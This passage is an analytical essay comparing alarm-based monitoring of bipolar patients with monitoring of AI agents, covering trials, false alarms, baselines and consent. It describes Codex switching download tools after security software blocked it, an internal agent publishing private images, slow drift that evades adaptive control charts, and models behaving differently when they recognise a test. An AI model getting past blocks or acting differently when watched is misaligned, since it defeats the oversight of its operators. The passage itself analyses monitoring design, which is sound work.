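If B and C are equal, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if the alarm is more likely to be true than false. In the control-chart study by Vazquez-Montes and colleagues, about 9% of the main chart's alarms for depression were true. At that predictive value, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if B is more than about ten times C. For the invented AI company, with a predictive value of 0.09%, B would have to be more than about 1,100 times C.

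The same rule can help choose between responses. Suppose a phone call does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false and brings a net benefit of 20 units if it is true, while changing medication does 10 units of harm or brings a net benefit of 30. The call is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is true is above about 5%, and changing medication is worthwhile above 25%. An alarm with a 9% chance of being true would justify only the call, although what the patient says might then justify changing medication.

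A monitor's alarms are usually more likely to be true when the score is far above the threshold than when it barely crosses it. A monitor can therefore be worthwhile on average even if its weakest alarms do more harm than good, in which case the designer should raise the threshold.

B is also smaller than the full harm of an episode, because acting doesn't always prevent one. Suppose a response does the same harm whether the alarm is true or false, and an episode does 100 times as much. At a predictive value of 9%, the response would have to prevent at least 11% of the episodes it was aimed at to prevent as much harm as it caused. If it prevented none and did no other good, no threshold would make the monitor worth using. Accuracy studies can't measure B, so researchers need trials that compare patients whose data somebody acts on with patients who receive other care.

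### The Copenhagen trials

Researchers in Copenhagen have run four randomised trials of phone monitoring in bipolar disorder, and none found a benefit. *Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2015) reported on MONARCA I. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (2019) reported on MONARCA II, and *Reducing the rate of psychiatric Re-ADMISsions in Bipolar Disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Tønning and colleagues, 2021) reported on RADMIS. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, 2026) reported on SmartBipolar, the most recent trial.

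| Trial | Patients | Length | Monitored group | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 | 6 months | Daily self-ratings, with a nurse who contacted patients if they seemed to be getting worse | Ordinary use of a smartphone | No significant effect on depressive or manic symptoms |
| MONARCA II | 129 | 9 months | A newer system with self-ratings, phone data and a nurse | Standard treatment | No significant effect on depressive or manic symptoms |
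| RADMIS | 98, recently discharged from hospital | 6 months | Self-ratings, phone data and a nurse | Standard treatment | No significant effect on the rate or length of readmissions |
| SmartBipolar | 201 | 6 months | Self-ratings and therapy exercises, with feedback from clinicians | The same without feedback, or mood ratings alone | No difference in mood instability |

In MONARCA I, the monitored patients scored about 2 points higher for depression, on a scale where joining the trial required a score of 17 or less. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.13 points lower to 4.17 points higher. Chance could explain the difference, but any real improvement in depression was probably tiny.

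The average differences in MONARCA II were smaller, with the monitored group scoring 0.61 points higher for depression and 0.25 points lower for mania. In further analyses, this group had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. Some patients in MONARCA I also had more depressive symptoms and fewer manic ones. But in RADMIS the monitored patients had slightly higher mania scores and no more depression than the control group, so the trials don't show a consistent side effect.

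RADMIS is also too small to rule out a large effect on readmissions. The estimated rate was 5% higher in the monitored group, but the confidence interval ran from a 46% reduction to a 91% increase. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026), a review of monitoring trials, reports that 53% of the comparison group dropped out, compared with 22% of the monitored group. Such uneven dropout makes the groups' symptom scores hard to compare.

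Monitored patients reported less stress in both MONARCA II and RADMIS, and a better quality of life in MONARCA II. These benefits may be real, but the patients knew which group they were in, which can influence how people answer questionnaires.

Astill Wright and colleagues combined the results of five trials in bipolar disorder, including the first three from Copenhagen. Manic symptoms were 0.16 standard deviations lower with monitoring and depressive symptoms 0.08 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. There were too few trials to combine results on relapse. One of the five, an American trial of a self-management app called Livewell, found no overall reduction in relapse among 205 patients, though low-risk patients seemed to benefit.

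### Why these trials can't give a value for B

MONARCA I, MONARCA II and RADMIS each tested several interventions at once. The monitored patients rated themselves every day, saw graphs of their data and could receive calls from a nurse, while the comparison patients had none of this. If the calls helped some patients but daily self-rating made others dwell on their low mood, the two effects could cancel out. Mühlbauer and colleagues designed a trial without self-ratings, in part because they suspected that entering depressive symptoms every day might make the symptoms worse.

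MONARCA II came closest to testing real-time prediction. According to Mühlbauer and colleagues, it aimed to test automated feedback based on phone data as well as self-ratings. However, its comparison with standard treatment can't separate the effect of that feedback from that of regular contact with a nurse.

SmartBipolar had a better comparison, because all three groups rated their mood daily. According to the trial's protocol, *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Kyster and colleagues, 2023), the clinicians' added role was to watch the self-ratings for signs of deterioration, discuss them at weekly staff meetings and help patients use the therapy exercises. The phones also collected sensor data, but the researchers intended these for later work on prediction. The trial therefore tested whether it helps to have clinicians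 watch patients' self-ratings, not whether alarms based on sensor data help.

The main outcome was mood instability, measured as the root mean square of day-to-day changes in self-rated mood. The difference between groups was 0, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.16. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a reduction of 0.2, which lies outside that interval, so this is fairly strong evidence against a benefit of that size. The trial was unblinded, but that would more likely have exaggerated a benefit than hidden one.

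Mood instability is an imperfect measure of illness, though. A patient who rated her mood at −2 every day during a month of depression would have an instability of zero. If a clinician's call had ended the depression after two weeks, the change in her ratings would have worsened her instability score. All the patients were also receiving specialist outpatient care, which left less room for improvement.

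### SBAA-BD

SBAA-BD, a German trial designed by Mühlbauer and colleagues, is a much more direct test of acting on passive alarms because it monitors two groups but sends psychiatrists the alarms for only one. The researchers planned to randomise 120 patients and follow them for 18 months, with monthly interviews by raters who did not know each patient's group.

The software tracks eight measures, such as daily steps, the length of phone calls and how long the screen is on. It raises an alarm when at least two of them stay in the highest or lowest fifth of the patient's baseline range for three days in a row. If all the measures and days were independent, a healthy patient would meet this condition on about one day in 150. But some measures are closely related, such as how often the screen turns on and how long it stays on. If two measures always moved together, that pair alone would meet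 the condition on about one day in 60. If consecutive days were also similar, the rate would be higher still.

The software also adjusts each patient's thresholds after errors, making them 5% less sensitive after a false alarm and 10% more sensitive after a missed episode. In the long run this would produce about two false alarms for each missed episode, but most patients would have too few episodes in 18 months for the thresholds to settle.

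The researchers expected alarms to halve the rate at which new episodes began, so that 41% of patients would relapse during the trial instead of 62%. They called this estimate conservative, but a monitor that caught half of all episodes, which would meet the BipoSense target for sensitivity, would halve the rate only if psychiatrists prevented every episode it caught. If it caught only 30%, as the main chart of Vazquez-Montes and colleagues did for mania, even perfect treatment could not halve the rate.

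In *Interventions for helping people recognise early signs of recurrence in bipolar disorder*, Morriss, Faizal and colleagues (2007) reviewed trials in which patients learned to recognise their own early signs. They found that this training delayed recurrence and reduced the share of patients admitted to hospital. Many of the trials lacked data on the main outcome, which could have biased the result, but the finding still suggests that acting early can help. Gupta, Astill Wright and colleagues (2025) have published a plan to update the review. However, a psychiatrist responding to a sensor alarm may have to persuade the patient that the warning is real, whereas a patient who recognises her own symptoms already believes it.

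The SBAA-BD researchers have published no results. A copy of the trial's registry record in Tundra Space's *Smartphone-based Ambulatory Assessment of Early Warning Signs* shows that the trial enrolled 148 people and finished on 31 May 2023, but not how many were randomised. The original plan was to enrol 180 people and randomise 120 of them. By 2019 the researchers had randomised 74, according to a conference presentation by Mühlbauer, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues, *Smartphone-gestützte Früherkennung affektiver Episoden in der Langzeitbehandlung bipolarer Störungen*. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues may have been including SBAA-BD when they wrote that every randomised trial of this kind had failed. But without published figures, nobody outside the team can tell whether the alarms were wrong, the calls came too late or the treatment did not work.

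### A positive trial

The Mental Elf's *Can a circadian rhythm app stop depression and bipolar relapse?* reviews a South Korean trial that had a much better result. Yeom and colleagues gave 93 adults with bipolar disorder or major depression a Fitbit and one of two apps for a year. The active app calculated how regular the patient's body clock was, forecast mood for the next three days and advised when to seek bright light. It also sent alerts when the rhythm became less stable. The sham app looked the same but always recommended light three hours after waking.

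The 38 people analysed in the active group had 15 mood episodes, while the 42 in the sham group had 53. More people dropped out of the active group, so the researchers repeated the analysis, pessimistically assuming that the app had not helped those people and that nobody who left the sham group had relapsed. The sham group's episode rate was still 1.75 times as high, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.88.

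This is the strongest evidence that a system based on passive data can prevent episodes, but it comes from one small trial whose senior author co-founded the company behind the app. Psychiatric News' *Stabilizing Circadian Rhythms Reduces Recurrence of Mood Episodes* reports that the researchers could not reliably record changes in medication. Only four of the 68 episodes were manic, two in each group, so the trial provides almost no evidence about preventing mania.

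The trial also doesn't show that the forecasts or alerts were responsible. The app gave patients advice about light every day, whether or not it predicted an episode, and a regular routine may have been enough to help them. A version with the same advice but no forecasts would test this. If daily advice is cheap and safe enough to give everyone, an accurate alarm isn't needed to decide who gets it.

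### False alarms and patients

A false alarm can worry a patient, particularly one who lost a job or a relationship because of her last episode. The Copenhagen results on stress suggest that monitoring doesn't usually make patients more anxious overall, but those patients had a nurse to interpret the data. Astill Wright and colleagues report that some patients find monitoring a burden because it reminds them of their illness. *Recommendations for Research and Clinical Implementation of Ambulatory Assessment* advises clinics to check for worse mood, stress and rumination in patients who monitor their mood.

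Needless treatment probably does more harm. ITAREPS, a Czech programme for schizophrenia, regularly sent patients and relatives questions by text message and alerted the psychiatrist if the answers suggested a relapse. The psychiatrist was supposed to raise the medication dose by 20% within 24 hours. If a clinic applied the same policy to the mania alarms from Vazquez-Montes and colleagues' main chart, it would raise the dose unnecessarily about 14 times for each time an episode was coming, and each increase could bring side effects such as drowsiness.

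According to *Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis*, psychiatrists in a randomised ITAREPS trial followed the protocol only 39% of the time, largely because it conflicted with their clinical judgement. The trial found no difference in how many patients stayed out of hospital for a year. Because the psychiatrists did not make most of the dose increases the protocol called for, this result is weak evidence about whether the increases would have worked. The trial is better evidence that psychiatrists may not comply when a clinic links an uncertain alarm to a drastic response.

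The earlier study *The Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Programme in Schizophrenia* (Španiel, Vohlídka and colleagues, 2008) reported 77% fewer hospital admissions after patients joined the programme, but it had no control group and compared patients with their own past. People often join such a programme after a bad period, and many would have improved without it.

False alarms can also make true ones less useful, because people who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. If a psychiatrist acts on only half of the true alarms, the monitor provides at most half of its potential benefit. C therefore includes some of the harm from later episodes that nobody responds to. The psychiatrists in ITAREPS may have had sound reasons for overriding particular alerts, so their 39% doesn't measure fatigue. In another study,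 compliance with the programme improved when nurses screened the alerts first. Screening also spares psychiatrists some of the false alarms.

### False alarms and AI operators

For an AI operator, false alarms most obviously waste reviewers' time. The invented company's monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms and 9 true ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 830 hours, or roughly 93 hours per harmful run found. At $50 an hour, that is about $4,600 per harmful run, which is well worth paying if the run would have exposed thousands of customers' records. But a reviewer who sees some 1,100 harmless runs for each harmful one could easily dismiss the harmful one too.

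Automatic blocking reduces how much people have to review, but it interrupts legitimate work. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* gives examples from seven days in June 2026. The company's software checks programs on customers' Windows computers against rules that engineers wrote to catch human attackers. Ordinary coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, triggered those rules.

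Rules about access to passwords and other credentials accounted for 56% of the blocks, counted by the number of machines affected. Many of these blocks came from a tool that lets an agent operate a web browser and decrypts the browser's stored data in the process. Sophos considered this "almost certainly benign", although malicious software steals passwords in the same way. Rules about running suspicious commands accounted for another 29%. One of these rules is more than five years old and detects an unusual way of formatting commands that agents now use.

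These percentages show which rules the agents triggered, but not how often they triggered any rule. Sophos doesn't say how many agent sessions passed without a block, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the data. The company says the change in what its rules catch is "not large yet".

In one case, Codex was trying to download an installer for the programming language Python from its official website, but the security software blocked its download tool. Codex tried several variations, then switched to another tool, which the software also blocked. The attempts lasted about ten minutes. The download was legitimate, but attackers also use both tools to download files and switch tools when one fails.

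Such an alarm is hard to classify as true or false, because the rule correctly identified a risky action but the purpose was harmless. Sophos plans to adjust some rules for known agents but keep others, because decrypting passwords is dangerous whoever does it. Exempting a known agent would reduce interruptions, but it would also help an attacker who had hijacked that agent.

Operators can become used to alerts too. OpenAI's staff may have taken the 27 June alert before the Hugging Face breach less seriously because a hacking test could easily explain it.

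### Pausing, undoing and treating

The decision rule favours acting on weaker evidence when the response imposes little burden and can be reversed. AI operators have more such responses than psychiatrists do.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | What it leaves in place if the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Phone a patient | A short conversation and perhaps some worry | The developing episode, unless the call leads to treatment |
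| Change a patient's medication | Possible side effects for days or weeks | Symptoms until the drug takes effect |
| Hold one action by an agent | A delay | Any harm from earlier actions |
| Pause the whole agent | A longer delay and perhaps a missed deadline | Any harm it has already done |
| Return an agent to an earlier step | Repeated work | Effects outside the restored system, such as a sent email |

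While deciding whether an alarm is true, an operator can save an agent's files and messages, stop it for an hour and resume from the same point. A psychiatrist has no equivalent way to pause a patient's mood, or to return the patient to an earlier state if the treatment turns out to be wrong. Admission to hospital may limit the harm a manic patient can do, but it disrupts the patient's life far more than a pause disrupts a coding task.

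Some evidence suggests that this kind of response works for agents. Dubey rescued nearly half of failed runs by returning the agent to an earlier step and naming the check it had failed. Those failures were wrong or missing answers, but retrying would be a poor response to deliberate misconduct because the agent might make the same choice again.

Pausing an agent that is restoring a hospital's computer system, even for an hour, could do more harm than the suspected fault. But blocking a single command can be too weak a response, because the agent may look for another route, as in the Codex case. If the alarm is true, pausing the whole agent is safer.

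Restoring a system can remove evidence along with the damage. When OpenAI rebuilt its server, for example, it erased the agents' message board. An operator should copy the records before restoring anything.

### Review after the event

Delay reduces B, because acting on an alarm can prevent only harm that has not yet happened. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended, so it could not stop an agent from publishing private images. It could still lead staff to take the images down, warn the people affected and change the agent's instructions before the next run. These responses might justify the reviews, even though they would not prevent the original harm.

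Late detection is often more useful for a mood episode, because an alarm in the first days of a depression still leaves time to shorten it or prevent a hospital admission. SBAA-BD's main outcome, the time until a new episode, would not capture this benefit. Its secondary outcomes might, since they include symptom severity and days in hospital.

Reviewing an agent's actions before they happen lets an operator stop harmful ones, but every false alarm delays somebody's work. The operator can limit the delays by holding for review only actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a file or deleting a backup. Reviewers can check edits to a saved draft later, because they are easy to undo.

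## Does a stable baseline exist to compare against?

A control chart relies on stationarity, the assumption that the average, spread and day-to-day correlation of normal behaviour stay as they were during the baseline. Single days can still vary, and a regular weekly cycle does little harm if the designer compares Saturdays with Saturdays. Lasting changes are harder to handle. Suppose the invented patient starts a job with early shifts and sleeps 6.3 hours a night instead of 7.5. Her EWMA chart will raise an alarm on the fifth day, just as it would if she were becoming hypomanic, and the alarm will continue for as long as she keeps the job.

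### Seasons

*Seasonality in mood disorders* (Kovtun and Rosenthal, 2024) reports that between 10% and 30% of people with mood disorders have episodes that follow the seasons. It cites a review of 51 studies in which mania peaked in spring and summer and depression in early winter.

Healthy people's behaviour changes with the seasons too. Kovtun and Rosenthal analysed wrist-sensor data from 23 depressed patients, some of them bipolar, and 32 healthy people in Bergen, Norway. Each extra hour of daylight was associated with 9.3 more units of daytime activity. Bergen has about 13 more hours of daylight in midsummer than in midwinter, so if the relationship held all year, activity would rise by about 120 units. In the study's other models, the difference between depressed and healthy people was 140 to 187 units. Someone comparing winter activity with a summer baseline could therefore mistake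 an ordinary winter for depression. However, the analysis used only two weeks of data per person, so it mostly compares different people at different times of year.

Correcting for the season can also hide an episode. If a patient was hypomanic last May and that month is the baseline for this May, the same behaviour will look normal.

A correction that suits one patient may not suit another. Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing seasonal and weather effects on depression and physical activity*, studied 428 people with a history of depression who rated their symptoms every two weeks. Over a year, one group's symptoms stayed stable, while three other groups had peaks at different times. With only one year of data per person, a summer peak could be a single depressive episode that happened in summer. Zhang and colleagues also sorted people by whether their symptoms rose or fell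 with the temperature, counting any correlation beyond 0.2 in either direction. With an average of about 29 ratings each, roughly three in ten people would pass that threshold by chance.

The season can also change how strongly a behaviour indicates depression. *Longitudinal Assessment of Seasonal Impacts and Depression Associations on Circadian Rhythm* found that low step counts were more strongly associated with depression in spring and summer than in winter. Subtracting the seasonal average from a patient's steps would not correct for this, because the same shortfall would still be weaker evidence of depression in winter than in summer.

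### Medication, phones and missing days

A new drug can change sleep and activity for as long as the patient takes it. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues expected their charts to behave differently with different medications but did not test this. A clinic could start a new baseline after each change of treatment, but the chart would be unusable for a month or more, often just after an episode. Ageing also changes sleep and activity. The change is slow enough to ignore in a one-year study, but not in a monitor that a patient uses for decades.

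A new phone can change the measurements even when the patient's behaviour has not changed. In *Comparative Assessment of Multimodal Sensor Data Quality*, iPhones had much more missing GPS data than Android phones, partly because of Apple's privacy rules. A patient who switched to an iPhone might therefore seem to visit fewer places, or might no longer supply any phone data. In *Prospective observational study on behavioral monitoring, disease progression assessment*, 88 of 202 patients with depression could supply no passive phone data because they used iPhones and the researchers' app ran only on Android.

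The way researchers fill gaps in location data makes the type of phone matter more. To save battery, the app that Guth and colleagues used recorded a new position only when the phone's motion sensor detected movement. They filled the minutes in between with the last known position, and these filled-in values made up about 87% of the 14.5 million positions they analysed. This is reasonable when the phone is lying still near its owner. But if the phone loses its signal during a day out, the data show the patient staying wherever it last recorded her. A phone with different battery-saving rules could therefore change her median time at each place, which was the study's most promising measure.

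BipoSense obtained data on 99% of days, but it paid patients €35 a month and interviewed them every two weeks. *Measuring Environmental and Behavioral Drivers of Chronic Diseases Using Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping* followed people in two long-term health studies, and they supplied data on an average of 53% of the days in a year. At that rate, a 28-day baseline would contain about 15 days of data, and the typical error in the invented patient's average sleep would rise from nine minutes to twelve.

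Filling in missing scores can create false alarms. When Vazquez-Montes and colleagues replaced each missing mania score with the patient's previous one, the number of alarms rose from 439 to 755, while the share that were true fell from 7% to 6%. One likely reason is that a repeated high score looks like the runs of high scores that some of their rules were designed to detect.

### Symptoms during the baseline

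The patient may not have been well during the baseline. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues counted a week as free of depression if the patient scored below 15 on the questionnaire, although scores of 11 or more indicate at least moderate depression. A patient could therefore have been moderately depressed for the whole baseline. If the limits were based on her own scores, she would have to become even more depressed to trigger an alarm.

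Requiring a longer period of good health excludes some of the people who most need monitoring. Guth and colleagues excluded one patient who did not have six weeks of euthymia in the year. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues started with 219 people. Of these, 146 had enough data and eight consecutive weeks without a severe episode, but only 100 met the requirements for a 20-week baseline.

### Personal and group baselines

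A personal baseline ought to help, because people differ in how much they sleep, walk and go out. *A translationally informed approach to vital signs for psychiatry* followed 131 outpatients with a history of depression or anxiety for 16 weeks. Their depressive symptoms were worse in weeks when they walked less and spent more time at home than they usually did. But people who woke at irregular times had more symptoms than those who woke at regular times. A personal baseline would discard that information, because it treats irregular waking as normal for anyone who has always done it.

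So far, limits set from a patient's own data have not improved the detection of bipolar episodes. *Predicting depressive and manic episodes in patients with bipolar disorder* reports that they did no better than established clinical cutoffs, but this finding applies only to measures that have such cutoffs, such as mood ratings. No cutoff exists for daily steps or phone calls, so a monitor that uses them has to take its limits from the patient's own data or from a group's.

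Personal limits also caught fewer depressive episodes than shared ones in the study by Vazquez-Montes and colleagues. One reason may be a shortage of baseline data, since patients had to supply scores for only four of the eight baseline weeks, and a standard deviation estimated from four scores is typically wrong by about 40%. With a 20-week baseline, each kind of limit caught 11 of 32 depressive episodes. Shared limits still caught more manic episodes (14 of 25, against 10), but these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

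Their definition of an episode also favoured shared limits. Patients counted as severely depressed when they scored 15, whatever their usual score. Someone who usually scores 10 is more likely than someone who usually scores 4 both to reach 15 and to cross a shared limit. A shared limit can therefore seem to predict episodes partly because it identifies the patients who are always closest to one. A personal limit could still be better for a patient who has been well for years and whose sleep suddenly changes. The compromise Schat and colleagues tested, which pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, may suit patients with little baseline data.

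### Changes in and around an AI system

An AI system's normal behaviour can change overnight if its developer replaces the model. Xie points out that even when the model stays the same, the system's users, its tools, the documents it retrieves and its rules for refusing requests may all change.

A change in who uses a model can look like a change in the model. Suppose a coding assistant refuses 1% of requests from ordinary programmers and 5% of requests from security researchers. If the researchers' share of requests grows from 10% to 40%, the overall refusal rate will rise from 1.4% to 2.6%, even though the assistant treats each group exactly as before. Separate charts for the two groups would avoid this false alarm, but each chart would have less baseline data. A new product has little baseline data even before it is split by group. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a hospital that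 has just installed an AI scribe.

How long a baseline lasts may also depend on the provider. Chauvin and colleagues detected an average of 2.2 suspected changes a year at each Fireworks endpoint, or one every five and a half months, but none at OpenAI's endpoints.

A provider can also disrupt monitoring, much as a patient's switch to a new phone can. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. Chauvin and colleagues' test requested only one token, so it stopped working there.

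### Agents that learn

Some agents are supposed to change their behaviour. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five GPT-4o mini agents, each with its own store of questions and answers. In each round, the agents asked one another questions. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, and the other 10, like a question about the weather, had answers that changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that updated their answers did much better, so in this system a change in behaviour was a sign that the agents were working properly.

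Helm and colleagues monitored the agents by asking them the same questions in every round and comparing the answers. They converted the answers into embeddings and reduced the differences between rounds to a single number for the whole group, which they plotted on a Shewhart chart. When they calculated the control limits from rounds 100 to 300 and kept them fixed, the number later drifted below the lower limit and the chart raised repeated false alarms. When they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 rounds, the limits moved with the number and most of the false alarms disappeared.

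This was a simulation with a few simple agents. The researchers also calculated each round's number using data from all the rounds, including later ones. A live monitor would not have that later data, so it might not work as well.

### When slow deterioration becomes normal

A baseline that updates automatically can adjust to harmful changes as well as harmless ones. Helm and colleagues made one agent start giving wrong replies. The chart with the updated baseline detected the change when it was abrupt. When the wrong replies became common gradually, the limits moved with them and the chart mostly failed to flag the change. The other agents learned from the faulty one, and their accuracy fell slowly and did not recover.

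Helm and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a slow enough change can go undetected by a chart of this kind. The proof assumes that the system is stationary apart from that change, which they acknowledge was not true even of their simulation. They also conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack.

The same thing can happen to a patient without anybody trying to evade the monitor. Suppose the invented patient's sleep shortens by two minutes a night. With a fixed baseline, her EWMA chart would raise an alarm on day 23, when she would be sleeping about 6.7 hours. If the clinic instead recalculated the baseline every day from the previous 28 nights, her running average would never be more than about 18 minutes below it, and an alarm requires 35. After two months she would be sleeping two hours less than she used to, and the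 chart would still not have raised an alarm.

Updating the baseline also limits how long the chart can recognise a sudden change. If the patient's sleep drops to 6.3 hours and stays there, the chart raises an alarm within days, but after four weeks every night in the baseline comes from the period of short sleep. The alarm then stops although she may still be ill, and when she recovers, her return to 7.5 hours can set off a new one. A CUSUM would not solve this because, as Helm and colleagues explain, its sum stops growing once the baseline has absorbed the change.

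A clinic could keep episodes out of the baseline by adding only days on which a clinician has confirmed that the patient was well, but this requires the frequent interviews that passive monitoring was meant to replace. It takes less work to keep the original baseline alongside the updated one and compare them every few months. If they have diverged, somebody can ask the patient whether she has a new job or has been sleeping badly. An AI developer could also compare old and updated baselines, and have a person read a sample of recent runs before accepting the new behaviour as normal.

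### Rerunning a model

AI developers can save a version of a model and give it the same prompt again, but psychiatrists can't return a patient to an earlier state for comparison. By regularly sending a fixed set of prompts to the deployed model, a developer can often tell whether the model or its users have changed.

| Scores on live traffic | Replies to the fixed prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
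| Changed | Unchanged | New users, tasks or tools |
| Changed | Changed | A change in the model, perhaps with other changes as well |
| Unchanged | Changed | A change in the model that the live scores don't measure |

As with log-probability tracking, the developer has to collect several replies to each prompt. The test can also miss changes in the model's behaviour on tasks that don't resemble any of the prompts.

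An agent is harder to rerun than a model because the websites and files it used may have changed. The developer can save what each tool returned and give the new version the same results. But if the new version takes a different step, the saved results no longer apply, and the comparison ends there unless the developer can recreate the whole environment.

### Many copies with the same faults

A developer can also build a baseline quickly. A company that runs 10,000 agent tasks a day collects as many observations in one day as a patient monitored nightly would provide in 27 years. But those runs are not independent, because a broken search tool or a popular news story can affect thousands of them at once. If the runs from one day had an average correlation of 0.01, then by the formula given earlier for correlated judges, 10,000 of them would provide about as much information as 99 independent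 runs. Spreading the baseline over more days would help more than adding runs on the same day.

Copies of a model also share its faults. When one patient at a clinic becomes manic, clinicians learn little about the others, but if one copy of a model can be tricked into deleting a customer's backups, the rest probably can be too. A company can compare copies to find one that an attacker has hijacked or that has unusual instructions, but this won't reveal a fault that they all have.

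A fault in a deployed AI system may have been there from the start, in which case the baseline includes it. Developers have no equivalent of the clinical interview that confirms a patient was well. Helm and colleagues warn that an agent that misbehaves during the reference period distorts the baseline the monitor uses for all later comparisons.

Reading a sample of the baseline runs is likely to reveal only fairly common faults. If one run in 1,000 contains some kind of misconduct, a reviewer who reads 300 random runs has a 74% chance of seeing none of it. Comparing the model with another company's might reveal more, but Hossain and colleagues' work on AI judges suggests that leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

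### Reactions to being monitored

People may behave differently when they know somebody is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect or reactivity. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that their patients knew the phone was recording their location and may have changed their habits. They reasonably doubt that anyone would keep this up for a year, but the baseline lasts only 28 days and usually comes near the start, when the effect is likely to be strongest. If a patient goes out more in her first month because she is thinking about the study, her return to her usual habits could look like the beginning of depression. Researchers could reduce this risk by discarding the first few weeks of data.

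Frequent assessments might themselves prevent episodes. Guth and colleagues mention this suggestion but found no evidence for it in BipoSense. The study had no comparison group without frequent interviews, so it could not test the idea properly.

AI models can react to testing too. Evaluators have found that recent models sometimes recognise a test, and that some behave differently when they do. If a model behaves better in tests, a baseline from pre-release tests will be too favourable. The model's ordinary behaviour after release may then trigger an alarm even though the model has not changed. Relying on repeated tests after release is more dangerous, because the model could keep doing well on them while behaving badly with real users.

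A patient may get used to wearing a wristband, but a model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier runs can't get used to a test, so any clue that it is being tested may have the same effect every time. This weakens the advantage of being able to rerun a model on a fixed set of prompts, because those prompts are themselves a test. Developers can make the prompts harder to recognise as a test by using recorded requests from real users, and can compare the results with the model's behaviour in live traffic.

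## Who consents to being monitored?

It would be a serious intrusion for a clinic to secretly use a patient's phone to record her movements, sleep and calls for a year. Her consent makes the same recording permissible. It also sets limits, because a patient who agrees to share her location with a research team hasn't agreed to share it with her employer. Consent also supports the cooperation that monitoring depends on, since a patient who resents being monitored can leave her phone in a drawer.

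Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues (2018), in *Data mining for health*, explain that valid consent requires full disclosure, adequate comprehension and a voluntary choice. Patients need to know who collects their data, where the data go, who can see them, what others may infer from them and how likely those inferences are to be wrong. A clinic that used the main control chart of Vazquez-Montes and colleagues, for example, would have to tell patients that about 93% of its alarms for mania were false.

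The name of a monitoring technique can make it harder for people to understand what they are consenting to. Mohr, Shilton and Hotopf (2020), in *Digital phenotyping, behavioral sensing, or personal sensing*, argue for terms that are meaningful to the people whose data researchers collect. A patient might sign up for "digital phenotyping" without realising that it involves tracking her phone.

### Consent in BipoSense

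Patients in BipoSense gave written consent and received a monthly payment and the option of a study phone. Of the 112 people who contacted the researchers, 53 agreed to screening and 31 (28%) enrolled. Guth and colleagues report that 25 people stopped responding, 18 lived too far away, 15 were ineligible and 4 had technical concerns, which leaves 19 who gave no reason. Some of those who stopped responding or gave no reason may have disliked the idea of being tracked, but the figures don't show how many. The study's nearly complete data therefore come from people who were willing to be monitored, and a clinic that offered the same app to all its patients should expect less cooperation.

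In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, an interview study of people with psychosis, some participants could think of nothing that would make them more comfortable with passive sensing. Others changed how they weighed its benefits and drawbacks as they learned more. The study recommends offering passive sensing as one option among several, without pressure to accept it.

A single signature also covers very different kinds of data. The review *AI-enabled passive digital phenotyping of experiential negative symptoms in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* recommends asking for consent to each kind separately, because someone may be happy to share step counts but not voice recordings. It also recommends renewing consent over time, letting patients pause data collection, and telling them in advance whether a clinician will hear about signs of deterioration.

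Location is especially hard to make anonymous. The BipoSense researchers removed names and other identifiers before their analysis, but a record of where a phone is at night and during working hours can still identify its owner. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. The BipoSense app could record a position every 5 to 10 seconds. Guth and colleagues therefore kept the raw GPS data within the research team and offered other researchers only daily summaries. This protects the patients but prevents outsiders from checking how the team turned positions into "places".

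### Agreeing when well and objecting when manic

Consent normally includes the right to withdraw. The review *Digital Technologies for Schizophrenia Management* argues that patients should be able to stop passive data collection at any moment. But if a patient agrees to monitoring when she is well, then switches it off because she is becoming manic and feels wonderful, her clinic has to decide which choice to respect.

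One proposed answer is a Ulysses contract, also called a self-binding directive, in which a patient consents in advance to compulsory care during a future episode. The name comes from Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens' song. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, who has had about twenty hospital admissions and lost everything in his flat during one manic episode. His family usually recognise the early signs, but at that stage P refuses treatment and seems too well for doctors to compel him. When well, he asks to be admitted at the start of the next episode, even if he still seems to have some control.

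Gergel and Owen propose a directive based on mental capacity, the ability to make a particular decision, such as whether to accept treatment. While well, the patient and a clinician list the behaviours that usually mark the start of an episode. For one patient, P, these include fast speech, irritability and "bible-bashing". If the listed behaviours appear, the clinical team offers the agreed treatment. If the patient refuses, doctors immediately assess his capacity, using the directive as evidence. They can compel treatment only if they find he has lost capacity. He can revoke the directive as long as he has capacity.

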